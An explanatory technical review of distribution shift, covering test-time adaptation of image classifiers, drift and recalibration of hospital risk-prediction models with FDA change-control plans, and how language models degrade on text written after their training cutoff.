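Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, calculate how many batches a model needs to recover after a shift. Let $\ell$ be the true loss, which requires labels, and $\psi$ the proxy loss that the method actually minimises, such as entropy. Their main assumption is that near the original weights

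$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle\;\ge\;\alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2-\zeta ,$$

with $\alpha > 0$ and $\zeta \ge 0$. The left side is the same product that Sun and colleagues used. If $\zeta$ is zero, the condition means that a small step along the proxy's gradient reduces the true loss at least $\alpha$ times as fast as a step of the same learning rate along the true gradient. In the earlier example, with gradients (3, 1) and (1, −1), the product is 2 and the squared length of the true gradient is 10, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.2.

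The term $\zeta$ allows the proxy to sometimes point the wrong way. It matters most near the best weights, where the true gradient is small and $\zeta$ can outweigh the first term. The proxy may then give no useful direction, and more images do not remove the remaining error.

The second important quantity is the effective batch size. Similar images in a row repeat much of the same information, so a batch of $B$ images counts as only

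$$B_{\text{eff}}=\frac{B}{C_\phi},\qquad C_\phi=1+\frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}} .$$

The parameter $\varrho$ describes how slowly the influence of past images fades. Knowing the stream so far can change the probability of any event $i$ steps ahead by at most $\varrho^i$. With $\varrho = 0.25$, $\sqrt{\varrho}$ is 0.5 and $C_\phi$ is 5, so 64 images count as 12.8 independent images. In the example of the feature averages, the typical error would rise from 0.1 to 0.22. With $\varrho = 0.81$, 64 images count as fewer than two. The formula comes from an upper bound on the noise, so a real batch may count as more independent images than the formula gives.

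Zhou and colleagues define recovery time $\tau$ as the number of batches after which the excess loss is below a target $\varepsilon$ with high probability at every later step. If $\zeta$ is small enough, then up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

$$\tau\approx\frac{C_\phi}{B\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon}.$$

They prove that a simple method can recover this quickly and that no method with the same kind of information can do substantially better. Halving the alignment makes recovery take four times as long. In a simulation with a single parameter and batches of 16, recovery took 4 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$, 19 with 0.2, 77 with 0.1 and 322 with 0.05.

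In a long stream of changing data, the model must recover after every shift. If $K$ shifts occur in $T$ batches and each recovery takes $\tau$ batches, the share of batches on which the excess loss is too high is at most $(K+1)\tau/T$, plus the small probability of failure after recovery. With 1,000 batches, nine shifts and a recovery time of 20 batches, the first term is 20%. With 49 shifts it reaches 100%, so the theory no longer guarantees anything.

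Zhou and colleagues tested the alignment condition by running Tent on ImageNet-C streams with increasingly strong grouping by class. They used the labels to measure how closely the entropy gradient aligned with the true gradient.

| Order of the images | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy from Tent (points) | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
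| Weak grouping | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Strong grouping | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| Strongest grouping | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

Within ImageNet-C, the alignment falls as Tent's benefit shrinks, and it is negative where Tent does harm. It is less useful for comparing datasets. Tent gained 23 points on CIFAR-10-C, where the alignment was only 0.066, but 14 points on CIFAR-100-C, where it was 0.705. Calculating the alignment also requires labels, which a deployed system does not have.

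Another limitation of the theory is that a model can recover fully by its definition and still make many mistakes, because "excess" loss is only the loss beyond that of the nearby weights with the lowest proxy loss. The proofs also assume that the proxy loss has a single lowest point near the original weights. In the experiment by Shamsi and colleagues, five runs reached almost the same entropy with very different accuracies, which illustrates the first problem and suggests that entropy may not meet the proofs' assumption in practice.

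### Different methods for different shifts

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 adaptation methods for CLIP in a shared code base. Some methods update parameters, as Tent does. Others keep a memory of recent images or statistics and leave the model unchanged. A third group uses only the current image, for example by voting over several altered copies of it. The table shows average accuracy for some of the strongest methods, with unadapted CLIP and Tent for comparison.

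| Method | What it adjusts | Natural shifts (%) | Specialised classes (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | Nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPS | A small offset for each class description | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta | A running estimate of class frequencies | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| Tent | Normalization layers | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| SAR | Normalization layers | 57.5 | 63.9 | 31.6 |
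| DeYO | Normalization layers | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

The natural shifts include sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The specialised tests include identifying particular kinds of car, aircraft, flower or pet. A different method scores highest in each column. DeYO gains 9.5 points on corrupted images but less than one on the other two kinds of test. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise and blur disturbing low-level image statistics, which normalization layers control. A sketch differs from a photograph in more than these statistics. Unfamiliar classes require information about the classes themselves, which a memory can collect over many images.

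Even with the best of these methods, CLIP's accuracy on corrupted images stays far below the 66.7% it reaches on ordinary ImageNet photographs. SAR and DeYO update the same kind of layer as Tent but score 4.7 and 8.0 points higher on ImageNet-C, so the choice of objective and of which images to adapt on matters a great deal.

Using more altered copies of each image can help as much as training on it for more steps. With a single update step, increasing the number of copies raised the accuracy of TPT, a method that tunes the text prompt, by 3.8 points. Taking 20 steps instead of one raised it by about four points and took 15 times as long. ZERO skips the update and takes a vote over the most confident copies. It scored 60.9% on natural shifts, against 59.9% for TPT. Niu and colleagues distinguish such methods, which use extra computation on an input and leave the model unchanged, from those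 that learn during use. A method that carries nothing over from one image to the next cannot collapse over a long stream.

The order of the images can even help a classifier. If the last 20 images all showed cars, the next one probably does too. On a stream that presented one class after another, most methods that Huang and colleagues tested performed about as well as unadapted CLIP or worse. MOON, which estimates the current class frequencies and adjusts its predictions to match, reached 71.0%. Its advantage grew as the classes became more strongly grouped, so a developer needs to know what kind of stream to expect.

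### Detecting when adaptation does harm

A developer who can't be sure what images will arrive needs a warning when adaptation fails. Falling confidence is an unreliable signal here because Tent raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right. Schirmer and colleagues built an alarm that accounts for this. It compares the adapted model's average error since deployment with the original model's error on source images, meaning images like those in training. The alarm goes off when the adapted model's error is higher by more than a tolerance the developer sets, such as five percentage points.

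The alarm estimates errors from uncertain predictions. It flags an image if one minus the highest class probability exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Some flagged images are classified correctly, so the alarm subtracts the share of source images that were flagged but correct. For classification error, the resulting lower bound is roughly

$$\text{average error}\;\ge\;\text{share flagged in use}-\text{share flagged but correct on source images}.$$

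Suppose the alarm flags 30% of the images in use, and 8% of the source images were flagged but correct. The average error is at least 30% − 8% = 22%. If the original error was 15% and the tolerance is five points, the limit is 20%, so the alarm should sound. The real procedure adds margins for sampling error, which kept the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 20% in the experiments.

A monitor for a frozen model can keep the same threshold, but this one has to change its threshold as the model changes. After each model update, it runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images and chooses the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers. If Tent has made the model more confident about everything, the threshold is adjusted to match. The method needs no labels from the new conditions, but the developer has to keep some labelled source images, which Tent does not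 require.

In tests with four adaptation methods, including Tent, SAR and CoTTA, the alarm went off within 25 steps on severely noisy images and did not go off on ordinary ones. It also soon detected the deliberate collapse to one class. It failed at first for methods that adapt only the final layer, because their confidence varied too little between images. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class representation worked better for these methods.

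The bound is valid only if correct predictions are not flagged much more often in use than on the source images, or if missed errors offset the increase. Schirmer and colleagues found that this condition held in nearly all their tests, but checking it requires labels from the new conditions. Unlabelled images alone cannot rule out the worst case, as with the swapped cat and dog labels.

The alarm can also be slow, because it tracks the average error since deployment. If a model has had a 10% error rate for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, its average passes 20% only after another 334 batches, even if the errors are known exactly. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that this delay may be too long where late detection has serious consequences, and suggest accepting more false alarms to get earlier warnings.

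## Hospital prediction models when patients and practice change

Hospitals use prediction models to warn staff that a patient may be developing a dangerous condition. These models calculate a risk score from data in the patient's electronic record, such as age, temperature, laboratory results and diagnoses. The data change when different patients arrive, when a laboratory buys a new test, or when doctors start to treat or record a disease differently. A hospital model usually keeps the same weights until its developer releases a new version, whereas some image classifiers adapt to new conditions by making their predictions more confident.

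In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that raised alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, a maker of record-keeping software. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that it had begun to produce spurious alerts because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population. The pandemic also caused concept drift, because the same body temperature now meant a different probability of bacterial sepsis.

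The Epic model is a logistic regression, not a deep network. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Even a model this simple depends on the conditions under which its developer fitted the weights.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%. Part of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, leaving sicker patients on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The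 rest came from additional alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures show the burden on staff but not how many alerts were wrong.

### Alarms when a disease becomes rarer

An alarm can become less reliable even if the disease looks the same as before. The flu clinic's fever rule detects 80% of patients with flu (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the others (its specificity). The table compares the rule's results for 1,000 patients at the clinic's original flu rate of 10% and at a rate of 2%.

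| Share of patients who are ill | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

This is label shift, with fewer ill patients to detect and more healthy ones to cause false alarms.

Sepsis models often work at the lower end of this range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At the chosen alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 36% of alerts would be correct in a hospital where 10% of patients had sepsis.

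Label shift also affects calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If patients given a risk of 30% develop the condition 30% of the time, the model is well calibrated at that level. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model developed in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used in one where 20% do. Under pure label shift, Bayes' rule gives the correct new risk $p'$ from the old risk $p$:

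$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)},$$

where $\pi_S$ is the old prevalence and $\pi_T$ the new one. Here the last factor is 0.25/0.111 = 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43, which become 0.96, so the correct risk is 49%. Without the correction, doctors would greatly underestimate the danger. Every patient's odds increase by the same factor, however, so the order of patients from lowest to highest risk stays the same.

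### Detecting a shift without outcome labels

The correction requires the new prevalence, but a hospital may not know its patients' outcomes for days or weeks. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues addressed this delay in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They used ten years of records from more than 143,000 general medicine patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their neural network predicted death in hospital. To detect shifts without knowing who had died, they combined a black-box shift estimator with a test called maximum mean discrepancy.

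The estimator uses only the prediction model's outputs. In its original form, it calculates new class frequencies with equations like the one that gave the clinic's flu rate from its fever rate. Comparing the model's outputs for earlier and recent patients is enough to detect a shift. If the model and the distribution of its inputs have not changed, the distribution of its outputs has not changed either. Under label shift, each class still produces the same distribution of outputs, so a change in the overall distribution means that the class frequencies have changed. Comparing outputs is also easier than comparing hundreds of laboratory values and diagnoses.

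Maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between two groups by comparing similarity within each group with similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)].$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are outputs for two randomly chosen earlier patients, $v$ and $v'$ are outputs for two recent ones, and the function $k$, called a kernel, measures how similar two outputs are.

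Suppose the model labels each patient "low risk" or "high risk", and $k$ is 1 if two patients' labels match and 0 if they differ. The model used to label 10% of patients high risk and now labels 30% high risk. The probability that two labels match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for two earlier patients, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for two recent patients, and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 for one of each. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if both groups had the same mix of labels.

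For numerical risk scores, a common kernel is $k(u,v)=\exp(-(u-v)^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. The discrepancy computed with this kernel can detect changes that an average would miss. If every patient used to score 20%, and now half score 10% and half score 30%, the mean is still 20% but the discrepancy is not zero.

Small samples differ by chance, so the program needs a threshold. A standard method is to pool the patients, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate the discrepancy for each split. The program detects a shift if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy as large as the one between the original groups.

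Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that maximum mean discrepancy works well on data with many variables if the developer chooses a suitable kernel. They recommend testing separately for a change in the data and for a drop in performance beyond a preset tolerance. With enough patients, even a trivial change in the data is statistically significant. The performance test generally needs outcome labels, as does any test for pure concept drift. The paper also cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

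### Transfer and updating in seven hospitals

Subasri and colleagues' detector found significant shifts for younger patients, for patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care, and between academic and community hospitals. It also detected changes during the pandemic and after the introduction of a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage.

Some seemingly minor changes also reduced accuracy. When doctors ordered fewer tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) or D-dimer (a marker of blood clots), predictions became worse for some groups, such as patients with respiratory or neurological disorders. Average accuracy across all patients can hide these losses.

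The researchers then tried two ways to continue training the model. The first was transfer learning, where they trained the model on data from one type of hospital and fine-tuned it for another. Community hospitals gained most from models pretrained or fine-tuned on their own data. Training on all seven hospitals together improved overall performance, but the improvement varied between groups of patients. A larger and more varied dataset therefore did not fully replace adapting the model to the hospital where it would be used.

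The second was continual updating, in which a detected shift triggered further training on recent patients. This worked better than leaving the model fixed, especially during the pandemic. Updating every 120 days on the most recent 60 days of data worked best. Updating too often, or on data from too long a period, risked making the model forget earlier patterns or overfit, which means learning accidental features of its training data. Training only on patients for whom the model had predicted a positive result, or only on those it had predicted correctly, worked less well than training on all of them. This is plausible because a model learns little about its mistakes from cases it already gets right.

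All seven hospitals are in one city, so the best schedule may differ elsewhere. The researchers also simulated deployment on past records, so doctors had not acted on the model's predictions.

### Stable ranking and rising alert rates

Shifts do not always make a model noticeably worse. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined two German hospitals, a community hospital with 189,775 cases and a heart and diabetes centre with 180,976. The researchers trained six transformers, one per hospital for each of three conditions: sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). They trained the models on earlier years and tested them, with fixed weights, on later years up to 2021.

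Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The table compares the first and last test years at the community hospital.

| Condition | AUROC, 2018 → 2021 (%) | Patients with the condition, 2018 → 2021 (%) | Patients with an alert, 2018 → 2021 (%) |
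|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 90.5 → 90.7 | 14.6 → 17.6 | 22.4 → 26.6 |
| Delirium | 97.6 → 96.2 | 2.2 → 2.6 | 10.8 → 15.4 |
| Sepsis | 96.3 → 95.6 | 1.7 → 1.7 | 11.9 → 17.2 |

AUROC did not differ statistically significantly between years at either hospital. But the share of patients with a sepsis alert at the community hospital rose by 45%, although sepsis was no more common. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably occurred because patients' records contained more observations than before. Records also grew longer at the heart and diabetes centre, but alert rates there hardly changed.

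AUROC cannot detect this kind of change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose five patients have scores of 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 9%, and the alert threshold is 5%, so two patients trigger alerts. If longer records raise every score by two percentage points, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but three patients now trigger alerts. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* that under covariate shift, a model may still rank patients correctly while the number above the treatment threshold changes substantially.

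Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the other hospital, but not for kidney injury at either. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from how the conditions were labeled. They identified kidney injury by applying fixed criteria to laboratory values, but took delirium and sepsis from diagnosis codes, which depend on how each hospital codes diagnoses.

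If only the calibration has shifted, full retraining may be unnecessary. The researchers used Platt scaling, which passes each raw score $z$ through

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

and fits only the two numbers $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is positive, the order of the patients stays the same. The method needs some recent outcomes, but far fewer than are needed to train a transformer.

The researchers also found no significant change in the models' clinical usefulness, which they measured by net benefit. With $N$ patients and an alert threshold of $t$, this is

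$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{correct alerts}}{N}-\frac{\text{false alerts}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For sepsis at the community hospital, $t$ was 2.67%, so one correct alert counts as much as about 36 false ones. The alert rate rose by 531 per 10,000 patients. Even if all the additional alerts were false, they would cancel the benefit of only about 15 correct ones. This weighting makes sense if a false alert leads to a brief extra check and a missed case may lead to death. However, every false alert gets the same weight no matter how many there are, so the calculation leaves out the risk that nurses start to ignore alerts.

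A lack of significant differences is also weak evidence that nothing changed. The AUROC for delirium fell by more than a point at both hospitals over the test years, and with so few cases per year, a significance test could easily miss a small real decline.

Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven kidney-injury models whose ranking of patients by risk stayed stable while their calibration worsened. In another study, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, models of hospital mortality remained effective for more than a year before gradually declining. A third study found strong evidence that models of heart-surgery risk in the UK deteriorated between 2012 and 2019. A hospital therefore can't rely on a fixed schedule or a single measure of performance to decide when to update a model.

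### Predictions that change the records

A model can also cause the shift. Suppose a model alerts doctors when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 30%. It predicts a 40% risk for 100 patients, and the alerts lead doctors to start early treatment that halves the risk, so the hospital records 20 deaths. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients and raise no alert. Doctors then do not start treatment early, and 40 of the next 100 such patients die.

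The 20 patients the treatment saved also make the original model look worse. Each had an alert and survived, so the alert counts as a false alarm in the records.

Vaid and colleagues simulated this feedback in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the results for three scenarios:

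- When doctors acted on a mortality model and the developer then retrained it once, it lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity.
- When a hospital had already used a kidney-injury model, a new mortality model trained on the resulting records lost 8–15% of its specificity.
- When the hospital used both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

The second result occurs because kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing the injury also prevents some deaths and changes the pattern that the new mortality model learns. Recent records are therefore not always better training data than old ones, even though retraining on them is the usual remedy for drift. The gains from updating in the seven-hospital study might shrink or reverse if doctors acted on the predictions.

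In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track the patients whose care a prediction has influenced. A developer could then exclude those patients from retraining or adjust for the treatment they received. Neither method fully solves the problem. If doctors act on most alerts, excluding the affected patients removes most of the high-risk cases, which the model most needs to learn from. The researchers also advise developers to simulate an updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

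### Locked models and planned updates

Developers usually lock a medical model, meaning they keep its weights fixed after release, mainly because the evidence for its safety comes from tests of one particular version. New weights could improve predictions on average but make them worse for a group of patients, and nobody would know without testing the new version.

In the United States, regulation can also discourage frequent updates. If software meets the legal definition of a medical device, its manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before changing it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining can be such a change, so frequent retraining could require frequent submissions.

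A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer describes future updates in its original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts. For an imaginary sepsis model, they might look like this:

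1. The description of modifications states what will change. For example, the manufacturer will retrain the model once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs and for the same use.
2. The modification protocol states how the manufacturer will develop, test and release the update. It might require a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90% on new test data, both overall and for each age group. If the retrained model falls short, the old version stays in use.
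3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the updates and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. One risk here is that earlier alerts have influenced the recent records.

FDA's 2024 version of the guidance states that test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. It covers both updates made by people and "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. The guidance therefore doesn't rule out a model that keeps learning, but the manufacturer has to specify the limits and tests in advance. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in other ways.

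A plan can cover only changes the manufacturer has foreseen. Yearly retraining might correct a gradual change in patients' ages, but it would have come too late for Michigan in April 2020. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the agency also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and it is seeking comments on how to assess their risks and monitor the devices after release (FDA, 2026).

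### Matching the response to the drift

In April 2026, Rotalinti and colleagues published the consensus view of a working group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. They propose that the response to drift should depend on its speed, size, cause and impact. Gradual drift might take five to ten years, for example as a population ages, while abrupt drift might appear within days or weeks. Size can be measured by the fall in AUROC, the increase in calibration error, or the number of patients whose treatment would change.

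When drift is sudden and large in a system that diagnoses or prioritizes patients, the group suggests steps such as suspending the system, investigating urgently and notifying the authorities. Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis alert fits this case. Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small drift in a screening system.

Models that fail in similar ways can need different fixes, depending on the cause. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening model that began to recall three times as many women for further tests, although neither the model nor the population had changed. A software update to the mammography equipment had altered the images, and the remedy was to recalibrate the decision threshold for the new software version. If new clinical guidelines had changed the definition of the disease, recalibration might not have been enough,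 because the model would still have been predicting the disease as previously defined.

The proposal sets no universal thresholds for warning or action. The group argues that each manufacturer has to set them for its own device, because a screening system can tolerate more false positives than a diagnostic system can tolerate missed cases. It also acknowledges that several kinds of drift can occur together, and that no reliable method yet exists to determine how much each contributes to a decline in performance. In sepsis prediction, for example, early treatment can simultaneously change patients' measurements, the tests that doctors order and patients' outcomes.

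## Language models and text written after their training data ends

Language models, like hospital models, go out of date as the world changes. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. Text written after that date can differ from the training text in its facts, words, topics and type of writing.

Facts change when, for example, someone new takes office. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Llama 2 with a September 2022 cutoff named Wolf when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, although Shapiro was governor by then. This is concept drift, because the correct answer to "Who is the governor?" had changed. New words and topics also appear, such as "COVID-19", which was hardly used before 2020 but soon became widespread. The kinds of text change more slowly. Web pages have grown longer over the years, and since late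 2022 many more of them seem to be AI-generated. New words and new kinds of text mainly change the inputs, so they are closer to covariate shift.

### Measuring the loss

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic measurement of how transformer language models perform on text written after their training data ends, in *Mind the Gap*. They trained a model with 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017 and tested it on documents from 2018 and 2019. A control model had the same design and amount of training text, but its text included documents from the test period that were not in the test set. They compared the two models' perplexity within each month, because some months have longer documents, which are harder to predict.

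| Test documents | Control's training text from the test period | Control's perplexity | Older model's perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (a larger collection) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

In every collection, the gap widened as the test documents moved further from the cutoff. It was largest where the control had the most recent text to learn from. Predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics.

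Errors on new words were much larger than these averages. In the WMT news, 287 words such as "Novichok" were common in the test period but rare or absent in training. The older model's perplexity on them was 110, compared with 22 for all words. The model could evidently use attention to copy a word it had not learned in training. The first time such a word appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the model could still attend to the first occurrence and 2,719 if it could not.

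A larger model, with 448 million parameters, had 5.5% lower perplexity overall, but its perplexity rose just as steeply with time. By the end of 2019, the smaller control model predicted better than the larger model trained on the old data. Both models are tiny by current standards, but adding parameters cannot give a model facts that nobody had written down before the cutoff.

### Training years against evaluation years

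*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from the 2013 mix. The drift within one collection could be as large as the difference between two collections.

Some of this reflects how people gather the text. Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. Results from a detector of AI-written text were flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. The other trends had begun years earlier, so AI-written text can explain only their recent acceleration.

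To find out whether these changes matter to a model, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's text and tested it on every year. The results form a grid, with a row for each training year $s$ and a column for each test year $t$. Each cell holds the excess loss

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$. Subtracting $L(t,t)$ removes the difficulty of the test year itself.

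Suppose, with invented figures, that the 2020 model has a loss of 3.00 on text from 2020 and 2.96 on text from 2015. Its loss is lower on the 2015 text because that text is easier to predict, but the 2015 model does better still, with a loss of 2.90. The 2020 model's excess loss on 2015 text is therefore 0.06. If the 2015 model has a loss of 3.12 on 2020 text, its excess loss is 0.12, which means its perplexity is about 13% higher than the 2020 model's.

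The real grids showed both of the patterns in this example. Excess loss was lowest near the diagonal, where training and test years are close, and grew smoothly as the years moved apart. It was also higher when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on a later one than in the reverse direction, and deployed models always face the harder case of later text. A plausible reason for the difference is that a page written in 2020 can discuss the events of 2015, but not the reverse.

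Developers normally train on many years of text at once, so Thomas and colleagues also compared models trained on all text up to a cutoff with models trained on only the last five years. On general web text and biomedical papers, the models trained on recent text usually predicted the following year's text better. On other scientific papers, they had no clear advantage. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling older text less often instead of discarding it.

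A benchmark score also depends on the dates of its questions. Two GPT-5.6 models scored lower on newer questions about scientific citations and higher on newer questions about the news. The news questions date from 2007 to 2020, long before these models appeared, so the models' training cutoffs cannot explain that trend. Across 19 open models and 12 benchmarks, the score on the latest year's questions predicted the score on the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. A developer choosing a model should therefore give most weight to recent test questions.

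### How much architecture matters

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared architectures by training each one on all data up to a given date and testing it on later periods. Their curves of accuracy against years since training come from 37,921 photographs of American high-school students taken between 1905 and 2013, where the task was to tell whether the student was male or female.

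Convolutional networks were the most accurate on portraits from the period covered by their training, at up to 93%, compared with 69% for a small dense network. Their accuracy also fell fastest on portraits from later years. As the time since the training period grew, the networks' accuracies converged and their ranking changed, and on the most distant years every network was close to guessing. Averaged over all later years, accuracy fell by about 14 points for the best convolutional networks and 7 points for the small dense network.

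Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate in one period, such as details of hair and clothing, are the first to lose their meaning. But a network that starts near 50%, the accuracy of guessing, has little accuracy to lose. The convolutional networks lost about a third of their advantage over guessing, and the dense network lost slightly more than a third. The convolutional networks still averaged 79% accuracy in later years, against 62% for the dense network.

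Architecture mattered less for text. On product reviews, networks that read the words in order predicted star ratings with an error of about 0.68, compared with 0.76 for a network that ignored word order. On later reviews, the errors rose to roughly 0.82 and 0.84, so most of the advantage disappeared. When sorting scientific papers by subject, all the architectures trained for the task initially scored within a point of one another, and they lost about three points on later papers.

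These text networks all received their input from RoBERTa, a frozen language model from 2019. A classifier trained on papers up to 2005 could therefore draw on word meanings learned from much later text. This probably makes text look more stable than it would with a language model that had not been trained on later writing.

### Extrapolating the weights

If a model's weights change steadily from month to month, a developer might try to guess next month's weights before next month's text exists. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this by extending the latest change:

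$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the newest weights, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$ for an earlier set, and $\alpha$ for the step size. If a weight was 0.50 in January and 0.56 in February, a step of one month predicts 0.62 for March.

Neither extrapolation nor averaging past models reliably beat the newest model. In tests on models with up to 770 million parameters, extrapolation consistently did worse than keeping the newest weights. In a diagnostic test on news summaries, Madaan and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using future data, and the best value was often below one, and sometimes negative, which means moving back towards the older weights.

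One reason extrapolating weights works poorly is that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network's output is $3h_1 + 5h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two hidden units. Another training run may produce the same two units in the opposite order, making the output weights 5 and 3. Extrapolating from this swap gives weights of 7 and 1, which compute a different function. Madaan and colleagues reduced the problem by starting each month's training from the previous month's weights. This helped every method, but not enough to make extrapolation worthwhile.

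Multiplying all the newest weights by a number slightly below one lowered perplexity on the news tasks, but it did not help consistently on other datasets. An earlier method, Time Vectors, was reported to extrapolate successfully, but it used unlabelled text from the future and was tuned on future examples. Without such data or an assumption about how the world changes, past weights do not determine future ones, just as unlabelled inputs do not determine the correct labels.

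### Supplying new text as input

Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its weights. A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can copy a new name or fact from its input. Lazaridou and colleagues found that an old cutoff hardly affects this kind of copying. On questions about news articles from 2009, with the article in the prompt, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained up to the end of 2009. But accuracy fell substantially as the training data got older when the models had to name officeholders without any supplied text. Retrieval still depends on the search program finding the right document and the model using a long prompt well.

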